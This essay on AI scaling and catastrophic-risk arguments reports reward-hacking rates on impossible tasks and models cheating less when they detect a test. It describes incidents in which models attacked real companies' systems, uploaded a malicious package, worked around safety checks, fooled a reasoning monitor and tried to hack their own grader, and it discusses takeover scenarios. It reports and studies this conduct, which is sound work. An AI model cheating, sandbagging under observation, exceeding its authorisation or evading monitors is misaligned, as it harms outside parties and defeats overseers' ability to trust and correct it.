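Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it consistently. Averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to their number, but an agent usually can't average actions such as sending an email.

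Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is some evidence against Hubinger's fear that long training will produce agents with stable goals of their own. But nearly all the measurements come from tasks with a clear right answer, where the reward in training probably matched what people wanted. With a badly chosen reward, they expect consistent error to dominate as models improve. Their result therefore makes reward hacking more important, but gives little evidence of how often it happens.

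### Cheating across releases

Anthropic measures reward hacking partly with impossible tasks. Since no honest solution exists, a model that appears to succeed must have exploited the test. It publishes results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary, gives these rates for two models from 2026:

| Impossible task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
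|---|---|---|
| Programming | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming, with an instruction not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen and mouse | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's screen and mouse, with an instruction not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The more capable model cheated less on all four tests. It also responded much better to the instruction, which did not help Opus 4.6 at all on the computer-use tasks. Both size and training changed between the releases, so the table can't separate their effects. Some of the differences may also be noise. The percentages for the programming test would fit 40 attempts, in which case the drop from 45.0% to 37.5% would be a difference of three attempts.

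Later releases did not improve steadily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the model's overall behaviour as slightly worse than that of Claude Opus 5 and better than that of Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but it was less honest under pressure than recent models. During internal use, it occasionally worked around safety checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, which could still mean several hundred cases in ten million responses. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that, without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests to its coding and computer agents less often than any other model compared. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work.

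The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests of models from several companies. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to break the rules at least some of the time, and that the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI infers that training, including alignment training, substantially shapes this behaviour. The monitor may have missed cases, so the rates are minimums. When AISI asked the models about their rule-breaking, the models called it wrong less than half the time.

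Even if the rate of cheating stays constant, the harm can grow, because a more capable model can find shortcuts that are harder to detect and do more damage. In one AISI test that was accidentally impossible to complete, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. The attempt did no damage and set off an alarm, but AISI says it could have succeeded against weaker security.

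Anthropic's newest model looks much better at first. METR considers Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average in tests designed to tempt models into cheating, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5.

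Part of this improvement may come from recognizing the tests. peralice added one line to a test's instructions, stating that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour:

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If Fable 5.2 behaves better when it has reason to think it is in a test, and can often tell without a hint, then a low average does not show how it behaves in ordinary work. peralice also found that the model's descriptions of some solutions gave slightly different numbers from those in its code, which made cheating look like honest work. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws. The post calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work. The comparison with and without the extra line covers only one test.

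Anthropic's own audits also show test awareness rising, from Opus 5 through Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2 in the figures that cheema lists. As it rises, falling rates of misbehaviour become weaker evidence that the models behave well outside tests.

### Models that entered real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to it. The models were an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unnamed research model. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

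Mythos 5 behaved worst. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with stronger hints that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

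Anthropic calls the faults biased reasoning and recklessness. The models were highly skilled, but they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they kept trying to complete the task even when this could hurt someone. No model in the four incidents tried to hide what it had done, work with other agents or pursue a goal beyond its task.

Capability alone does not explain why the models behaved differently. The research model was roughly as capable as Mythos 5, but it checked whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica, and stopped its attack once it recognized the mistake. Stopping was partly luck, because the model continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, the model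 went ahead much less often.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates carry over to real systems. It could not find a single cause in its training, but adding more alignment tasks to RL reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. That experiment changed the training method directly, so it is better evidence of a cause than any comparison of releases.

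Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. A monitor that later read Mythos 5's reasoning missed the incident because the reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated.

A separate incident involved Mythos 5, in a test where AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%). Anthropic's finding of no concealment covers only the other four incidents.

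### Oversight

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people oversee frontier models are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining to a greater ability to reason without writing the reasoning down. The connection with scaling is unusually direct, because better pretraining means lower prediction error. The same reduction in error that makes a model more useful can leave its developers with less written reasoning to read when they want to know why it did something.

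## The argument that continued scaling is a reason for alarm

The case for alarm starts from the same rising curves as the case for optimism. It has four premises:

1. AI systems will keep becoming more capable.
2. Developers neither choose nor foresee everything that a model learns at scale.
3. Alignment and oversight improve more slowly than capability.
4. Competition leaves developers little time to correct their mistakes.

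Together these claims imply that someone will eventually build a system that can do enormous damage and behaves in ways nobody intended, and that they will not find the fault in time. The argument holds even if most models behave well, because a single bad one might be enough to cause that damage.

The usual reply to the first premise is that text, chips or money will run short. A shortage would slow progress, but AI systems that help with research might keep it going. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the AI Futures Project (Lifland, Halstead et al., November 2026), forecasts that in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown, a company will do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group's most bullish member had previously given even odds that this would happen before 2029. The group changed its forecast because METR estimated that Anthropic's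 progress had doubled in speed, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. METR's estimate has a wide range, so the forecast is very uncertain too.

The third premise is harder to judge because capability and alignment are not measured in the same units. The best reply to it is that better models give alignment researchers something worth studying. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that working on the alignment of 2023's models was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, whereas today's models are a gold mine. Anthropic's audit results improved during 2025, though AISI has since found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

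In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) counters the fourth premise by arguing that companies also compete to be responsible. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. But many people in the industry doubt that this is enough. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

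### The boat that circled for points

The boat-race agent that Clark recalled in his speech is a well-known illustration of the second premise. He and Amodei described it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the game, CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that an agent learning to score would also learn to race. Instead, the agent circled in a sheltered lagoon with three targets, as the Manhattan Institute recounts.

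An example with invented numbers shows why this was the better strategy. Suppose each target is worth 10 points. A boat that finishes the course in two minutes and hits 20 targets on the way earns 200 points. In those two minutes, a boat that hits the three targets in the lagoon every ten seconds earns 360 points, and it can keep scoring after that.

DeepMind (2020) traces the fault to reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless the rewards are "potential-based". To make them so, a designer gives every position a value, Φ, and rewards the agent only for the change:

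reward = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position).

If Φ is the distance covered along the course, the boat gains points by moving forward and loses the same number by moving back. A full circle therefore earns nothing if later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

The designers had chosen the reward but had not foreseen the strategy, though they could see what was wrong as soon as they watched the boat. Language models are more difficult, because nobody can write down a Φ for helpfulness, and training on one kind of task can change behaviour on others. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) describes an experiment with Anthropic's real training environments, in which researchers told a Claude model not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. The model cheated, and then became destructive in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The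 researchers solved this by telling the model to cheat whenever it could, to help them understand the environments better, so that cheating no longer implied a bad character.

This example also provides the best reply to the second premise. Developers don't have to foresee everything a model learns, as long as faults show up early and they can correct them. Leike's team reduced blackmail in Anthropic's tests in much the same way. The reply doesn't cover faults that stay hidden until a model can do real damage.

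### Branwen on reassurance

In 2020, when most researchers dismissed the scaling hypothesis, Branwen attacked both their forecasts and their reassurances about risk. *The Scaling Hypothesis* calls the reassurances meaningless, because the researchers would have offered them whether or not the hypothesis was true.

This is a point about probability. A statement is evidence only if people are more likely to make it in one case than in the other:

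new odds of danger = old odds × P(reassurance if there is danger) / P(reassurance if there is none).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of danger. If experts would reassure the public 95% of the time when there is no danger and 90% of the time when there is, their reassurance lowers that estimate only to 19%. If they would instead reassure the public only 10% of the time when there is danger, it would lower the estimate to under 3%.

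Branwen thought the experts of 2020 resembled the first case because they had no account of how AI progress happens, had not predicted GPT-3, and named no result that would change their minds. He compared their tone to that of a 1940 *Scientific American* article that told readers not to worry about an atomic bomb. The British bomb project had already begun, and the first bomb was built five years later.

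His argument makes reassurance uninformative, but it does not make danger more likely. Warnings are also uninformative when they come from someone who would give them whatever happened. By this standard, Amodei's recent warnings are more informative than most because he has changed his position. He thinks that proposals to slow down made little sense in 2023, but he now wants slower progress. The employees' statement also provides some evidence, since many signatories could lose money if AI development slowed.

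In an appendix, Branwen argued that large models may learn to act as agents even if nobody wants them to. Text is full of people making plans, so a good predictor of text must be able to imitate a planner, and a sufficiently accurate imitation of a planner can plan. Removing human text from the training data might not prevent this. People often predict a river's course as if the river were looking for the lowest route, because that is much easier than calculating every current. A network trained on many different physical systems might find the same shortcut of identifying the quantity a system minimizes and working out the steps that minimize it, which is also how an agent plans.

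Branwen could not say how many systems it would take, or how varied they would have to be. The question is less urgent now because developers train models to be agents on purpose. But the argument still supports the second premise, because it suggests that filtering the training data may not let developers control what a model learns.

### Yudkowsky and Soares, and Carlsmith's objections

The most extreme version of the argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). Its central claim, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods even remotely like today's, every person on Earth will die. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has since joined Anthropic, examines one of the book's main arguments in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). It goes roughly like this:

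1. Training gives AI systems a tangle of strange, alien drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour.
2. The world that such a system would most like is worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent system can get what it most wants.

Carlsmith finds the first step plausible but uncertain. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but the animals had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't aim at it directly. A language model has already learned concepts such as honesty and harm from human text, and later training can use them. He adds that people who became more worried when Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved strangely should become less worried when later assistants mostly don't.

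He objects mainly that the argument sets too high a standard. A system that reshapes the whole world to suit its own values would need almost perfect values, and he would be nervous about a human being in that position too. But developers are trying to build systems that follow instructions safely and let people correct them. An image classifier may mistake a specially altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus and still recognize ordinary gorillas. Similarly, strange drives would cause a catastrophe only if they affected behaviour in the situations that matter and led to a grab for power.

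In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against assuming that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice. It might behave well for many reasons that would stop applying once it no longer needed people. They have a point about testing, because no safe test can fully reproduce the first real opportunity to take over. Carlsmith also concedes that, as Hubinger worries, it is hard to get an agent to do long-term work without seeking the power that would help it succeed. But he doesn't think anyone has shown that doing so requires perfect values.

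The book's near-certainty is its weakest feature. If each of the three steps had an 80% chance of being right given the ones before, the conclusion would have a 51% chance of being right. That would be an excellent reason not to build superintelligence, but it would not justify stating flatly that "everyone dies".

### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

Amodei reaches a less certain kind of alarm from an optimist's forecast. He believes that if AI keeps improving at its present rate, it will surpass people at almost everything within a few years. He asks readers to imagine that his country of geniuses appears around 2027 with 50 million inhabitants. A national security adviser would have five worries:

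- The country might have hostile intentions of its own.
- Terrorists might hire its inhabitants.
- A dictator or company that controlled it might use it to seize power.
- Even peaceful trade with it might cause mass unemployment and concentrate wealth.
- The world might change too fast for people to cope with the side effects.

On the first worry, Amodei rejects the idea that training inevitably makes AI seek power. He thinks this view mistakes a vague argument about incentives for proof, and wrongly assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, replies that the number of goals makes no difference. He argues that a superintelligence that wants paperclips, staples and a hundred other things causes the same outcome as one that wants only paperclips, and that writers use the single goal because it is easier to explain. This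 reply addresses the objection about a single goal, but not the more important part of Amodei's doubt, which is whether training produces a system that relentlessly pursues any set of goals.

Amodei's version of the argument does not depend on any one account of how things go wrong. He argues that models develop many strange behaviours, some of which will be persistent and coherent and some destructive, so a very capable model could eventually develop one that is all three. He expects models to become more coherent as they take on longer tasks. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent the longer the models worked, though they tested mostly tasks with clear right answers.

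He also thinks well-behaved AI systems might not keep bad ones in check, because the industry uses similar training methods and perhaps only a few base models, which could make all the systems fail in the same way. He considers tests before release unreliable too. When Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it treat a test as real, the model behaved worse.

The danger from terrorists doesn't depend on misalignment. Amodei argues that few people have both the skill and the wish to cause mass death, and that having one may even make the other less likely. If one person in a million had the wish, one in 100,000 had the skill, and the two were independent, the expected number of people with both would be 0.08 in a population of 8 billion. If an obedient AI system gave everyone the skill, the number would be 8,000. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why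 Amodei wants safeguards against misuse even if alignment succeeds.

In January Amodei called the odds of overcoming the risks "good". He also wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing AI development was untenable because authoritarian countries would continue. He proposed denying those countries advanced chips so that democracies could give up some of their lead to work on safety. He called the wider difficulty a trap, since AI is so valuable that societies struggle to restrain it at all. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei was dismissing people more worried than he was as "doomers" while ruling out most of the measures that might help but would require sacrifices.

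### Four positions

Some people expect a great deal from scaling and fear the result. One is Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human preferences. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he expects very rapid progress soon, thinks AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

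People who doubt scaling can still fear what AI will become. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that another hundredfold increase in scale would not transform everything. But he also supported the July statement, writing that future AI will be extraordinarily powerful and will require unprecedented measures, such as those the statement proposes. These views are consistent because, if AI still needs a new idea, someone may find it after companies have built enormous data centres, which could let them scale it up very quickly.

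| | Does not expect catastrophe | Fears catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expects much from scaling | Adrià Garriga-Alonso: ordinary training already aligns models, and each model can help supervise the next | Paul Christiano: progress could outrun alignment and security within a year |
| Expects less from scaling | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: AI will spread over decades, like electricity, so institutions can adapt | Ilya Sutskever: AI still needs new ideas, but future systems will be powerful enough to require unprecedented measures |

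Amodei thinks the odds are good but still wants to slow down, so he doesn't fit fully into either group. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is in a similar position. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported in September 2026 that Hubinger put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, although he considered current models low-risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10% thinks humanity will probably survive, but that risk is still higher than any aviation authority would accept when certifying an aircraft.

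### Whether forecasts leave time to prepare

If developers could forecast when models will gain a dangerous ability, they could agree on a threshold and have safeguards ready before a model crosses it. Scaling laws make such forecasts more plausible for AI than for most new technologies.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that a large model's loss is predictable, but its specific abilities and what users will ask it to do are not. The paper argues that the predictable loss encourages companies to build such models quickly, even though the unpredictable abilities and uses make the consequences hard to anticipate. Forecasts of loss may therefore do more to attract investment than to help anyone prepare.

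Anthropic's current rules for chemical and biological weapons set two thresholds, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapon and a higher one for help with new kinds. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that the tests would catch a sudden change in advance.

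Better tests could give more warning of some changes. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that all-or-nothing scoring can hide steady progress, so testers who measure each step of a dangerous task may foresee a jump that testers who score only the whole task would miss. But testers can measure only the steps they know about, and a more capable model might find a different route.

Fast progress also shortens the warning that tests can give. If the length of the tasks that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a model that can handle tasks a quarter as long as the dangerous ones is about seven months from being able to do those too. If testers underestimate its present ability by a factor of two, they have only half that time. Even tests done before release can come too late, because a company may already have spent months using the new model to build the next one.

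### From transparency to testing

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, used the scaling laws to argue for legislation. Congress can take years to pass a law, but he expected another year or two of scaling to be enough to produce what he called a "country of geniuses". Until then he had mainly supported transparency laws, because detailed rules written before the risks took shape might have imposed costs and missed the real dangers. Claude Mythos Preview, which he said had disrupted cybersecurity, convinced him that the risks had arrived.

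He proposed independent testing for every model above a certain amount of compute, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government could block an unsafe model, much as an aviation authority can ground an aircraft. He added that the most powerful systems might later need stricter treatment, closer to that of nuclear materials.

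Compute is a convenient trigger for regulation because a developer knows it before training begins. But better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. At the historical rate of about 2.8-fold a year, a model trained two years later could match an earlier one with about an eighth of the compute, so lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover models of the same ability.

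### From testing to slowing down

By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems, including some unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed starting with outside evaluators inside AI companies, followed by coordination among democracies and finally agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

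In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader control over the pace of development. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's parameters, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

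The AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median delay of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Waiting periods have more effect, if companies keep to them throughout the period of fastest progress:

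| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model of AI progress and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay stayed proportional to the wait, gaining one year would take a waiting period of nearly six months. All these estimates assume that AI contributes heavily to research. If it contributes less, waiting will delay progress less, but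 there will also be less acceleration to restrain.

Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants companies to pause research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 km/h when the driver should stop. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post replies that the delay is only one of several sacrifices, and that Anthropic is also moving many researchers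 from capabilities to alignment and safety.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei published his September essay. The law Amodei outlined in November would partly meet Karpf's objection by letting a government agency block dangerous models and lengthen the waiting period. Until such a law passes, Anthropic can shorten or abandon its own waiting period.
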